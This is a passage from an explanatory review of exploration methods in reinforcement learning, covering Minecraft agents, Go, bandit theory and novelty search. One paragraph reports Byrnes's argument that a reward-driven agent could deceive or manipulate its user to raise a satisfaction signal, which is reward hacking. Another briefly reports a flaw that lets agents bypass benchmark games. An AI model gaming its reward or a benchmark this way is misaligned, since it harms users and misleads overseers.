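4. A policy learned to predict each player's next action from past images alone, which researchers call *behavioural cloning*. It then trained further on videos of the first few minutes of play.
5. Reinforcement learning improved the policy in ten-minute episodes, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

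The final agent obtained an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of episodes, a diamond in almost 20 per cent and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. The figures for human players with the same goal were 57, 15 and 12 per cent. Although the agent had learned from people, it outperformed them on the first two items.

Baker and colleagues also trained agents without some of the stages. An agent that began reinforcement learning with a random policy earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. Another that skipped the extra training on early play learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but not to smelt the iron. The researchers think its pretrained policy smelted iron too rarely, even when it had the materials, for the reward to reinforce it. Such a prior helps only if the agent already sometimes produces the right behaviour.

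An agent can also lose prior knowledge before it needs it. While the policy learns to chop wood, the updates can overwrite skills that are not yet rewarded, such as smelting. Baker and colleagues therefore penalised the agent for departing from its pretrained policy. Without the penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 of the 1.3 million episodes, and the agent obtained only the earliest items. However, the penalty also discourages methods that people do not use.

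The recordings cost less than the pretraining. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings would have worked almost as well as 1,962, and the researchers estimated that the contractor data they needed cost about $2,000. Pretraining the largest policy took about nine days on 720 graphics processors (GPUs).

### Diamonds without human data

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Nature, 2025) describes DreamerV3, an agent that found diamonds without human recordings. DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what the agent will observe after an action, what reward it will earn and whether the episode will end. The agent plays, trains the world model on its stored experience, and improves its policy on imagined sequences of about 15 steps that start from situations it has already encountered. Another network estimates the reward beyond those steps. DreamerV3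 has no curiosity reward apart from a small bonus for keeping its choices varied.

The world model lets the agent learn more from what it has seen, because the agent can start many imagined attempts from a rare success. The model starts with no information about Minecraft, so it is not a prior in the same sense as the videos.

All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, using one GPU for about nine days. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that only 0.4 per cent of episodes included a diamond by the end of training. Three other learning algorithms found none in the same environment. The agents received 1 point for each of 12 items, and these three algorithms had average rewards between 5.1 and 7.1, compared with 9.1 for DreamerV3.

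| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | About 70,000 hours of video, plus labelled play | None |
| Reinforcement learning | About 14 billion frames | 100 million steps |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | 25 simplified actions |
| Crafting | Dragging items with the mouse | A single command |
| Breaking blocks | Normal speed | Faster |
| Longest episode | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
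| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% |

The success rates are not directly comparable because Video PreTraining had about 140 times as much practice in the game, while DreamerV3 had longer episodes and much easier controls. The hardware figures are not directly comparable either. The Nature paper compares DreamerV3's single GPU with the 720 GPUs used for Video PreTraining, but those 720 trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, and the agent that found diamonds started from a smaller policy with 248 million.

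Prior knowledge matters most for the controls. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* calculates that an agent choosing at random among 25 actions would have about a 10^−560 chance of holding the attack button for 400 steps, and concludes that nobody could discover this without priors about how humans use computers. Even with Baker and colleagues' figure of 60 steps, the chance would be only about 10^−84. DreamerV3's designers avoided the problem by making blocks break within a few steps. In effect, they built into the environment some of the help that Baker and colleagues' agent got from video.

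Both agents also earned rewards for items along the way, and people who knew how to reach a diamond chose those items. Even the agent trained without human data therefore relied on human knowledge. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that recordings can get an agent past controls that random behaviour cannot master, and that a world model can find a distant reward without recordings if the designer makes the early steps reachable.

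### Practising inside a model of recorded play

A later agent, Dreamer 4, combines the two approaches. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of the contractors' play with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. It first learned a world model from the recordings, then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally practised inside the world model, without acting in the real game at any point during training.

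In 1,000 test episodes of 60 minutes each, Dreamer 4 obtained an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of episodes and a diamond in 0.7 per cent. A policy that started from Gemma 3, a general model of images and text, and learned from the same play obtained an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. Practice in the world model also gave better results than imitation alone, especially for the hardest items. Here too, people supplied the plan, a fixed sequence of tasks that guided the agent towards the diamond.

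Dreamer 4 used about 28 times less data than the Video PreTraining agent, which Baker and colleagues trained on 70,000 hours of filtered web video. The paper's figure of 100 times less is based on the 270,000 hours they collected before filtering.

The advantage of this approach is that a robot can practise in a world model without breaking anything. But the agent can find only what the model gets right. A person who tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's world model completed 14. The model kept only 9.6 seconds of context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes became unclear or changed. When the researchers held back all footage of the Nether, a region of the game full of lava, the model predicted it poorly. With video of the region but no record of the players' actions there, it recovered about 76 to 80 per cent of the benefit of full action records, depending on the measure. So a designer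 may need footage of every kind of place the agent will explore, but records of actions from only some of them.

### Where human data can hold an agent back

The best-known case against training on human data comes from Go. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, starting from random play, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), it did so after three days of training and also found new moves.

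*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives ratings of 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four.

The match doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a simpler search. DeepMind ran a closer comparison by training a network of the same design to predict experts' moves. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player became stronger within a day. This shows that imitation alone limits how strong a program can become, but leaves open whether a program that started from human games and then trained by self-play for just as long would end up weaker.

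Human games may also have been a shortcut to knowledge that self-play would have found anyway. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, even though it was trained without human games. To the extent that this holds, leaving out the human games mainly made training longer.

The usual reply is that few tasks resemble Go. Its rules are exact, so a program can simulate millions of games without error. The score also measures what the designer wants, because there is no unintended way to win. Self-play also helps exploration because every finished game has a winner, so even two random players produce a reward that separates better play from worse, whereas a random player in Minecraft may never collect a log. An agent can most easily do without human data when it can reach its first successes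 alone.

### The "era of experience"

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton, extends the argument to AI in general. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton co-wrote the textbook discussed at the start. They argue that human data is running short in fields such as mathematics, programming and science, and that it cannot contain discoveries people have not yet made. They expect agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. Rewards would come from an action's measured effects in the world instead of a person's judgment of the action before anyone has seen its results.

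"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) forecasts that experience will come to outweigh human data. One of its examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematical proofs, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated about 100 million of its own. The example supports the forecast, but it also shows prior knowledge from people getting the search started.

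Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues for such a start in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), his response to an interview with Sutton. A zebra can run soon after birth, so animals do not learn everything from experience. They inherit much of their ability through evolution. Karpathy regards pretraining on human text as a crude substitute for evolution that gives reinforcement learning something to build on.

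In a 2025 reply to the essay, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects to the rewards. He argues that an agent which pursues a measured signal of its user's satisfaction has a reason to deceive or manipulate the user if that raises the signal. This would be reward hacking, and human data alone would not prevent it.

Karpathy's point and the essay's are partly compatible. The results from Minecraft and Go suggest using human data to reach the first rewards, then relying on it less as the agent's own experience becomes more informative. How quickly to reduce that reliance remains an open practical question, because the Video PreTraining agent lost useful skills when nothing kept it close to its prior.

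### Asking a language model what is worth trying

Demonstrations show an agent how to do things, but they don't help it choose among goals that nobody has demonstrated. A reward for learning progress is not enough either, because an agent in Minecraft could learn to stack two blocks, then three, then four, and make measurable progress forever without learning anything useful. Several methods use a language model to filter out such goals.

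ELLM, which Du, Watkins and colleagues described in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), turns the agent's situation into text and prompts a language model to suggest goals. If the agent stands next to a tree, the model might suggest chopping it down. After each action, a program describes what happened, and the agent gets a reward if the description is close enough in meaning to a suggestion. In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, agents with this reward covered more of the game's sensible behaviours before they had a task. When later given a task, they usually did as well as or better than the alternatives.

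OMNI (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) chooses tasks by estimating whether the agent is making progress on them and using a language model to judge whether they are interesting, given what the agent can already do. In environments that the researchers had filled with trivial variations and tasks that were too hard, agents that used both criteria learned more of the worthwhile tasks than agents that chose at random or by learning progress alone. This matters most when the set of possible tasks is unbounded, because an agent might never run out of trivial ones.

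SENSEI (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) works from images and needs no written description of the situation. It has four steps:

1. An agent explores with a reward for ensemble disagreement and stores the images it sees.
2. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, looks at pairs of these images and picks the more interesting one of each pair.
3. A smaller network learns to turn these choices into a score, so the agent does not have to query the large model at every step.
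4. A new agent learns a world model that also predicts the score. It heads for situations that score highly and, once there, tries actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

In simulated robot tasks and video games, SENSEI's agents interacted more with meaningful objects than agents guided by disagreement alone, and their world models helped them learn later tasks faster. SENSEI's last step sensibly uses the language model's judgement to guide the agent to an object such as a drawer, and curiosity to get it to find out how the drawer works.

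These methods inherit the weaknesses of human priors. In an environment like the game where spikes looked like ice cream, a model that relies on appearance would probably send the agent to the spikes. The model might also rate a goal as dull because people seldom write about it. A designer can limit the damage by keeping some reward for novelty or information gain that does not depend on the language model.

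### Changing a robot's instructions

Many recent robot policies follow written instructions, so designers can use a language model more directly. In *Prompt Driven Exploration*, Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026) make a robot explore by changing its instruction while leaving the reward unchanged. In one test, a simulated robot arm told to "close the microwave" picked up a mug and stalled, apparently because the scene resembled a task from its training. When told to "push on the microwave door until it shuts", the same policy sometimes succeeded without further training.

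In their procedure, the robot first attempts the task under the original instruction. A vision-language model examines recordings of these attempts, works out how they failed and writes new instructions. The robot tries these while its policy stays fixed, and the results guide further rewording. Reinforcement learning then starts with the resulting instructions. The robot keeps to one instruction during each attempt and earns 1 point if it completes the original task, whether or not it followed the new wording.

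Each update adjusts the robot's behaviour under both the new instruction and the original one. As the original instruction begins to work, the program uses it more often, because it is the only one the finished robot will receive.

Ordinary *action noise* makes small random changes to the robot's movements, so the arm would usually still reach for the mug, but a new instruction can change the whole plan. Jiang and colleagues compare changing the plan this way with posterior sampling, the family of methods that includes Thompson sampling.

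On one simulated task, the success rate rose from 4.3 per cent at the start of reinforcement learning to 77.7 per cent after 120 training steps. On another, it was still zero after 30 steps but reached 81.8 per cent after 120. Agents with action noise or an RND bonus scored zero at every reported point on both tasks. The researchers acknowledge that the improvement on the second task may have come from other tasks the policy was learning at the same time.

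Adding noise to the policy's weights produced early success rates of 33.3 and 47.1 per cent on these two tasks, but both fell to zero by step 120. Early success therefore does not help if training fails to preserve it. Variety was not enough either, because when Jiang and colleagues replaced the chosen instructions with random rewordings, the agent did about as well as with action noise.

They also tested three tasks on a physical robot arm. The method tripled the initial policy's average success rate in under an hour and, after 128 attempts per task, had more than twice the success rate of action noise. This is encouraging because failed attempts on a robot take time, but three tasks are a small sample.

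The method can bring out only movements that the policy can already produce, so it would not teach a robot a new skill by itself. It also gave no lasting advantage with language models. On a set of programming problems, it learned faster at first, but the standard method performed better by the end. On 30 competition math problems, the two methods ended with equal performance.

### Exploring games without instructions

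A language model that knows a lot about the world can still explore badly. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), Pan, Xie and Wilson tested models on Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements such as water and earth to make new ones. Most models found fewer elements than people. The models mainly tried combinations whose results were uncertain, whereas people also considered which elements would allow further combinations, a form of empowerment.

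The researchers then examined the models' internal activity. Information about uncertainty and the model's choice appeared in early layers, and information about empowerment appeared in later ones. They concluded that the models commit to a choice before taking its future value into account. This evidence is only suggestive, because the order in which information appears does not prove that it causes the choice. The exception was OpenAI's o1, which writes out long reasoning before answering and did better than people.

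Those models date from 2024 or not long after, and a newer benchmark shows how much has changed. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of turn-based games whose goal and rules the agent has to discover. According to *Sensi* (2026), the agent sees a grid of up to 64 × 64 coloured cells and has a few unlabelled actions, one of which selects a cell. The largest grid has 4,096 cells, so there are about 69 billion possible sequences of three selections. If the agent assumes that only ten objects matter, only 1,000 sequences remain. That assumption is the same prior that Dubey and colleagues found so important for human players.

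An early preview of the benchmark left more room for systematic search. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), agents could take up to 96,000 steps in a game, and the number of actions only broke ties between agents that had completed the same number of levels. In the full benchmark, the score depends on the square of the agent's efficiency relative to people, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as people to finish a level earns a quarter of the points.

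People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. The best score by any leading model at the benchmark's release was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (*ARC-AGI-3*, revised April 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Because the scoring squares the ratio of human to agent actions, an agent could score 62.7 per cent by finishing every level in about a quarter more actions than the human reference.

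In the same September report, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its actions and manages its memory. That harness used memory features designed by OpenAI, so the foundation uses the 62.7 per cent score to compare the model with others. The gap between the two scores suggests that an agent's exploration depends heavily on how well it keeps track of what it has tried.

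A harness can also supply a prior about how to explore. *VISTA* (2026) instructs the model to state what it expects to see before each action and list the visible changes afterwards. The model keeps a guide to the game in a file and revises it as evidence comes in. These instructions contain no information about any particular game, but they make the model check its assumptions, which the players who went straight to the princess had no reason to do.

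High scores on such games are evidence of good exploration only if simpler methods fail. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, claims that simpler methods work on all 25 public games. By his count, ten can be beaten by a single blind action and eight by repeating one action 50 to 200 times, while the other seven need little more. He also reports a software flaw that bypasses 18 of the games in one step. The ARC Prize Foundation's scores come from games it does not publish, so this criticism applies to them only if those games have similar weaknesses. A designer who uses the public games to compare priors should first run an agent that repeats one action and one that acts at random.

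## Searching a set too large to cover

A prior can shrink a search enormously and still leave an agent with more candidates than it can try. Even with the brass-key rule, the corridor has about a million sequences, and a robot that takes a minute per try would try only 1 per cent of them in a week. The robot has to choose which small part of the set to search.

Theorists study this decision as the *infinitely many-armed bandit*. In each round, the agent either pulls an arm it has already tried or draws a new one from a probability distribution called the *reservoir*. *Bandits in Prod* (2026) applies this model to tuning a computer system while people are using it. Each combination of settings is an arm and each request the system serves is a pull, so trying a bad combination gives some user a worse result. *Adaptive Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits* (2025) concludes that the agent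 has no hope of finding the best arm because it cannot try every arm even once.

### How many arms to draw

The agent can still look for a good arm by testing a sample of them. If the sample is too small, it may not contain a good arm, and if it is too large, the agent cannot test each arm often enough to tell which is good.

Suppose an agent can run 10,000 tests on arms whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. The agent divides its tests equally among the arms it draws, then picks the arm with the most successes, breaking ties at random.

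| Arms drawn | Tests per arm | Average success rate of the chosen arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 67% |

With ten arms, the agent can usually identify the best one, but that arm is not especially good. With 10,000 arms, the agent tests each arm only once. About half succeed, and it has no basis for choosing among them.

The right number depends on how common good arms are. Carpentier and Valko make the field's standard assumption that the share of arms within ε of the best possible score is roughly ε^β, where β (beta) describes the reservoir. If β is 1, as in the table, about 1 per cent of arms score within 0.01 of the best. If β is 2, only about one arm in 10,000 does, so the agent has to draw many more. The assumption requires a best possible score, so it does not cover problems with no ceiling on reward, which the next section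 discusses.

### When to discard an arm

An agent can do better than dividing its tests equally, because a few failures are enough to reject a bad arm. Chan and Hu (2018), in *Infinite Arms Bandit*, describe a method called the *confidence bound target*. It counts failures or other costs, so a lower score is better, and it assumes that the reservoir contains arms with costs arbitrarily close to zero. The agent sets a target ζ (zeta) for the average cost and then follows four steps:

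1. Draw a new arm and play it.
2. Calculate the arm's average cost m so far, and the standard deviation s of its costs.
3. Calculate an optimistic estimate of its true average cost, which is the larger of m/b and m − c × s/√t. Here t is the number of times the agent has played the arm, and b and c are numbers that grow very slowly with the total number of plays.
4. If the estimate is at or below the target, play the arm again and return to step 2. Otherwise discard the arm for good and return to step 1.

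The m/b part of the estimate lets the agent reject terrible arms quickly. The other part keeps it from rejecting a mediocre arm until the evidence against that arm is statistically convincing. The agent may take a long time to reject such an arm, but it loses little reward in the meantime because the arm is nearly good enough.

With 10,000 plays and failure rates spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, the best target is about 1.4 per cent. Chan and Hu set both b and c to the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of plays, which here is about 2.2. The agent discards any arm that fails within its first 31 plays. An arm that fails half the time lasts two plays on average. An arm that fails 1 per cent of the time meets the target, but it has a 27 per cent chance of failing early enough to be discarded. Losing such an arm matters less than it would with a short list of arms, because the reservoir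 contains others as good.

The target comes from a simple calculation. Imagine an agent that learns an arm's true failure rate as soon as the arm fails once, and keeps the arm if that rate is at most ζ. A share ζ of all arms pass, so the agent goes through about 1/ζ arms, at a cost of one failure each. The arm it keeps has an average failure rate of ζ/2, and the agent plays it for nearly all of its n plays. The expected number of failures is therefore about

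1/ζ + nζ/2,

which is smallest when ζ = √(2/n). With 10,000 plays, this gives about 71 failures during the search and 71 afterwards. A less demanding target of 5 per cent would give 20 and 250, because the agent settles too soon. A target of 0.2 per cent would give 500 and 10, because it searches too long.

The total regret at the best target is √(2n), and Donald Berry and colleagues proved in 1997 that no method can do better in the long run with this reservoir. Chan and Hu prove that their method achieves the same total in the long run, although it has to estimate failure rates. For other reservoirs, the best achievable regret grows as n^(β/(β+1)). With 100 times as many plays, total regret grows tenfold when β is 1, about 22-fold when β is 2 and about 32-fold when β is 3, so the regret per play shrinks in all three cases.

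A rule that discards every arm after a fixed number of failures does much worse. Its regret grows as n/log n, almost in proportion to the number of plays n, because it eventually gives up even an excellent arm instead of settling on it.

In practice, too little may be known about the reservoir to calculate ζ. Chan and Hu instead set the target to the total cost so far divided by the number of plays planned. The target starts near zero, which makes the agent try many arms, and rises as costs accumulate. This version can also return to an arm it had set aside. It does not quite achieve the smallest possible regret, because an agent that finds a good arm early cannot tell whether good arms are common or it was lucky.

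An agent that has settled on one arm can also lose reward if that arm gets worse. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025) allows an adversary to change an arm's rewards after the agent has drawn it, while new arms still come from the original reservoir. The agent has to keep checking the arm it has chosen, but it can always replace one that has worsened with a new draw.

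If only the final choice matters, as in a search for a biomarker, the agent can draw more arms because failures along the way do not count. Carpentier and Valko's method for this case, SiRI, draws all its arms at the start and tests each once. It then repeatedly picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate and doubles the number of tests on that arm. When the tests run out, it returns the arm it tested most.

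The expected gap between that arm and the best possible one shrinks roughly as 1/√n when β is below 2, and as n^(−1/β) when β is above 2. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many tests when β is 1 and about 16 times as many when β is 4. Carpentier and Valko prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than a constant or logarithmic factor.

### What random draws can promise

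An agent that can score each candidate exactly needs only one test per candidate, and can get a useful guarantee without knowing β. The chance that n independent random draws all miss the best 1 per cent of a set is 0.99ⁿ. To bring this down to 5 per cent, the agent needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

so 299 draws give it a 95 per cent chance of including at least one candidate from the best 1 per cent. For the best 0.1 per cent, it needs 2,995. The size of the set does not appear in the calculation, so the same 299 draws are enough for a million candidates or for infinitely many.

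A sample large enough to probably include a high-ranking solution can still be very unlikely to include the best one. The corridor has 1.1 trillion possible sequences, and 299 draws have about one chance in 3.7 billion of including the best. Aiming for a top share one-tenth the size takes about ten times as many draws. To have a 95 per cent chance of drawing a sequence from the best millionth, an agent would need about 3 million draws.

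A high rank need not mean a high score either. Only one of the corridor's sequences earns anything, and 299 draws will almost certainly miss it. And "the best 1 per cent" means the best 1 per cent of the distribution the agent draws from. If the agent writes computer programs by choosing characters at random, even the best 1 per cent will probably not run, whereas 299 draws from a prior that favours working programs might include something useful. A designer may therefore gain more from improving the prior than from adding a few hundred draws.

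*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) proves a related limit for arms whose average rewards are independent. After T rounds, an agent has drawn at most T different arms, so it cannot do better than if someone had told it at the start which of those T was best. Naming one of 1,000 arms takes about 10 bits of information, and one of a million takes about 20. Multiplying the number of rounds by 1,000 therefore adds at most another 10 bits' worth of performance. To do better, an agent has to use the arms it has tried to learn about untried ones.

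### What makes an infinite set searchable

*On Local Regret* (Bowling and Zinkevich, 2018) gives an example in which an agent cannot learn to reduce its regret. In each round, the agent picks a whole number and earns 1 if it is above a hidden threshold, and 0 otherwise. An adversary who knows how the agent chooses sets each threshold so high that the agent has at most one chance in 1,000 of exceeding it. The agent therefore earns at most 0.001 per round on average, however many rounds it plays. Any single number above the highest threshold so far would have earned 1 in every round, so the agent's average regret is at least 0.999 whatever method it uses.

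The search is difficult because the adversary can always set the threshold above the numbers the agent tries, which it couldn't always do if the set had a largest number. Unbounded rewards are not the cause, since the rewards in this example never exceed 1. If the threshold stayed the same, an agent that doubled its number each round would eventually pass it, and would need only 20 rounds to pass a threshold of a million. But without knowing the threshold, no one could guarantee in advance how many rounds would be enough.

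The example rules out a guarantee for every infinite set, so any guarantee has to rest on some further assumption. *Smoothness* is the most common one. It means that nearby solutions have similar scores, as the engineer with the dial assumed. Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces*, prove that the expected regret of Thompson sampling over T rounds is then at most

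√(Γ × T × log N) + L × ε × T.

L is the most the average reward can change per unit of distance, and N is the number of points needed for every option to lie within ε of one of them. Γ (gamma) is an upper limit on the agent's regret relative to the information it gains.

On a dial that runs from 0 to 1 with L = 1, 50 evenly spaced points can put every setting within 0.01 of a point. Treating all the settings near a point as equivalent reduces total reward by at most 10 over 1,000 rounds. The infinite number of settings no longer matters, because the formula contains only the 50 points.

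With ten dials at the same spacing, the number of points rises to 50¹⁰, or about 100 million billion. The formula contains only the logarithm of N, which grows tenfold, but Γ may grow far more if the agent learns nothing about distant points from a test at one point. Gouverneur and colleagues assume that Γ has a limit and show that it does when the reward is a weighted sum of the settings. In that case, the agent learns about the whole set from every test, and the limit grows only in proportion to the number of dials. Assuming only that the reward is smooth is much weaker, because a smooth reward can still have a narrow peak that the agent will miss unless it tests nearby.

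An agent that knows what share of solutions are good can search without knowing which solutions are close to one another. *On Regret with Multiple Best Arms* (Zhu and Nowak, 2020) studies a set of n options, of which m are equally good and better than the rest. It measures difficulty by n/m, because drawing about that many options at random gives a reasonable chance of including one of the best. A catalogue of 100,000 films with 1,000 excellent ones is therefore as hard to search as a catalogue of a million films with 10,000 excellent ones. In both, 100 random draws have a 63 per cent chance of including an excellent film.

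The agent usually does not know how many of the options are best. Zhu and Nowak prove that no method can be the best possible at every level of difficulty. If a method performs as well as possible when at least half the options are best, its regret on some harder problems grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. A method designed for those problems would keep the growth to about T^(3/4). But if the agent knows the average reward of the best option, it can come close to the best possible regret at every level, because it can tell whether the options it has drawn include a good one. A designer who cannot estimate how common good solutions are may still be able to say what a good score would be.

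*Partial credit* lets an agent improve a solution piece by piece. Suppose a visitor to the corridor has to submit all 20 keys at once and learns only how many were right. She can change one key at a time and keep each change that raises the count. She needs at most 1 + 20 × 3 = 61 tries, the same as in the door-by-door search, even though she never sees which door stopped her. If she learns only whether all 20 were right, she may have to try all 1.1 trillion sequences.

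Bowling and Zinkevich do something similar by changing the standard of comparison. The designer links each option to a few neighbours, and the agent's regret compares the option it chose only with that option's neighbours. In one of their tasks, an agent sets a list of variables to true or false and earns a reward of 1 when its choice satisfies a rule that it sees afterwards. With 20 variables, there are about a million combinations, but each has only 20 neighbours, which differ from it in one variable. If the options split into independent parts like this, the agent can learn about each part separately, and its total regret under one version of this standard is at most the sum of the regrets for the parts.

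This *local regret* can approach zero even in an infinite set, without assuming smooth rewards, but it is a weaker guarantee. If the agent in the number game names 5 while the threshold is 100, it earns nothing yet has no local regret, because the neighbours 4 and 6 would also have earned nothing. The designer therefore has to choose neighbours that put better solutions within reach of worse ones, and that choice is again a kind of prior.

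### Searching for new behaviour instead of a high score

A score that gives partial credit can lead a search in the wrong direction. A robot in a maze may get close to the exit by entering a dead end, and an algorithm that rewards closeness will keep it there. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's *novelty search*, which they tested on such mazes in a 2011 study, ignores the distance to the exit.

The method evolves a population of neural networks, each of which steers a simulated robot. The program records where each robot finishes. A robot's novelty is the average distance from that position to the nearest positions among those of the other robots and an archive of unusual past results. The program then makes slightly altered copies of the networks whose robots had the highest novelty, and repeats the process. It also checks whether a robot has reached the exit, but uses this only to stop the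 search.

In a maze with deceptive dead ends, novelty search found a successful robot in 39 of 40 runs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*. Selecting robots for their closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 of the 40, no better than selecting them at random, which succeeded in 4.

When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls enclosing the maze, so that robots could wander across the empty ground outside, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. The goal-directed program succeeded in 2, which was not significantly different. In the closed maze, the robots soon finish in all the places that are easy to reach, and after that a robot can do something new only by getting past more walls. In the open version, a robot can always finish somewhere new by driving off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about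 the maze.

The number of possible behaviours does not explain the failure by itself. In the closed maze, Lehman and Stanley also described each robot by its position at 200 moments instead of one, which gave 400 numbers per robot and a vast number of possible descriptions. Novelty search performed about as well as before. They suggest this was because their networks start small and grow gradually, so the search reaches simple behaviours before chaotic ones. A coarse description that distinguished only 16 areas of the maze did more harm. The search took about three times as long, though it still did much better than the goal-directed program.

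These results suggest that novelty is a good guide only when the environment limits how an agent can be different. The same applies to the curiosity rewards in earlier sections. For example, an agent that gets a bonus for each new state can collect it forever in an endless empty field by walking in a straight line.

Lehman and Stanley's remedy is *minimal criteria novelty search*. The designer sets a condition, and a robot that fails it cannot reproduce, however new its behaviour is. In the open maze, the condition could be that the robot finishes inside. This limits the search as the missing walls would have, without steering it towards the goal. In their 2010 experiments on two maze tasks, the method evolved solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or goal-directed search.

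If the condition is so strict that no robot in the initial population meets it, the search has nothing to select and is random until one does. If it is too loose, the robots wander as before. The condition can also exclude the only route to a solution, as a mistaken brass-key rule would. For example, if robots could reach a maze's exit only by going around the outside, the condition above would rule out every solution.

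Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, let mazes and the agents that solve them evolve together, requiring them to meet minimum conditions rather than maximise a score. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes through them. This is useful to a designer who wants varied problems and solutions, but less useful to one who needs to solve a particular maze.

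### Letting the searched region grow

A designer can start with a small region of the set and extend it as the agent learns. This is a problem for an agent that explores by information gain, because it needs a probability for every outcome, including rooms it has never seen and cannot list.

Mobin, Arnemann and Sommer (2014), in *Information-based learning by agents in unbounded state spaces*, solve this with a *Chinese restaurant process*, a probability rule named after a restaurant in which each new customer either joins an occupied table or starts a new one. If the agent has taken an action t times in a given room, and this has led to room i on nᵢ of those occasions, then

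probability of room i next time = nᵢ / (t + θ),

probability of an undiscovered room = θ / (t + θ).

θ (theta) sets how strongly the agent expects new rooms. Mobin and colleagues let the agent estimate it from the number of different rooms it has found. If ten attempts have all led to the same room, θ is about 0.34 and the chance of a new room on the next attempt is about 3 per cent. If they have led to five different rooms, θ is about 1.7 and the chance is about 15 per cent. The agent therefore continues to see an action as promising if it has often led somewhere new, and soon stops if it keeps leading to the same room.

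The agent uses these probabilities to calculate how much information it can expect from each action. It also plans several steps ahead, so it will cross familiar rooms to reach unfamiliar ones. When it discovers a room, it adds the room to its model and can then plan over a larger region.

In a closed maze of 36 rooms, the new agent learned more slowly than a similar agent that knew the number of rooms in advance, but far faster than agents that acted at random, chose their least-used action or tried to visit all rooms equally. In an endless maze with traps that are hard to leave, the new agent explored a large area evenly, while the agent that chose its least-used action stayed in a much smaller area around two traps.

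Mobin and colleagues also gave each room in the endless maze a reward equal to its distance from the start. After 750 steps of exploring and 250 of collecting reward, their agent had earned 1,053 and the least-used-action agent had earned 812. This reward favours whichever agent travels farthest, so the test is weak evidence about tasks in which the reward lies close to the start. Planning takes longer with every room the agent discovers. The method also requires separate rooms that the agent can recognise without error.

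For continuous settings, such as temperatures or doses, designers often use *Bayesian optimisation*. A statistical model uses the tests so far to predict the score of every untested setting and estimate how uncertain each prediction is, assuming that nearby settings have similar scores. The program then tests the setting with the highest optimistic estimate, such as the prediction plus two standard deviations.

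The designer normally has to fix the range of each setting, and the program can never find a solution outside that range. Without limits, the program can keep jumping to distant settings, because the model returns to its initial guess and full uncertainty for settings far from any it has tested. If the initial guess is 50 with a standard deviation of 10, every distant setting has an optimistic estimate of 70, two standard deviations above the guess. Suppose the program has found a setting that scores 60, and no optimistic estimate nearby is above 65. It will then jump to a distant setting, and if the result there is poor, there will always be another distant setting with an estimate of 70.

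An *expanding search region* prevents these jumps. The program searches a modest range first, then widens it around the best result so far and searches again. If the best result is at the edge of the range, that is a good reason to widen the range in that direction. The program should widen the range slowly when there are many settings, because doubling the range of each of ten settings makes the region 1,024 times as large.

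Alternatively, the designer can leave the range open and have the model predict lower scores farther from the starting point. If the predicted score falls by 5 for every unit of distance, a setting four units away has an optimistic estimate of 50 instead of 70, and the program will test it only if the estimates for nearer settings are below 50. Scores that are higher than predicted raise the estimates for the settings around them, so the search can still move outward from good results. Both approaches assume that good solutions are more likely near the starting point. They will be slow if the best settings are far away, and they need a meaningful measure of distance, which is harder to define when the candidates are sentences or programs.

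## Deciding when to stop exploring

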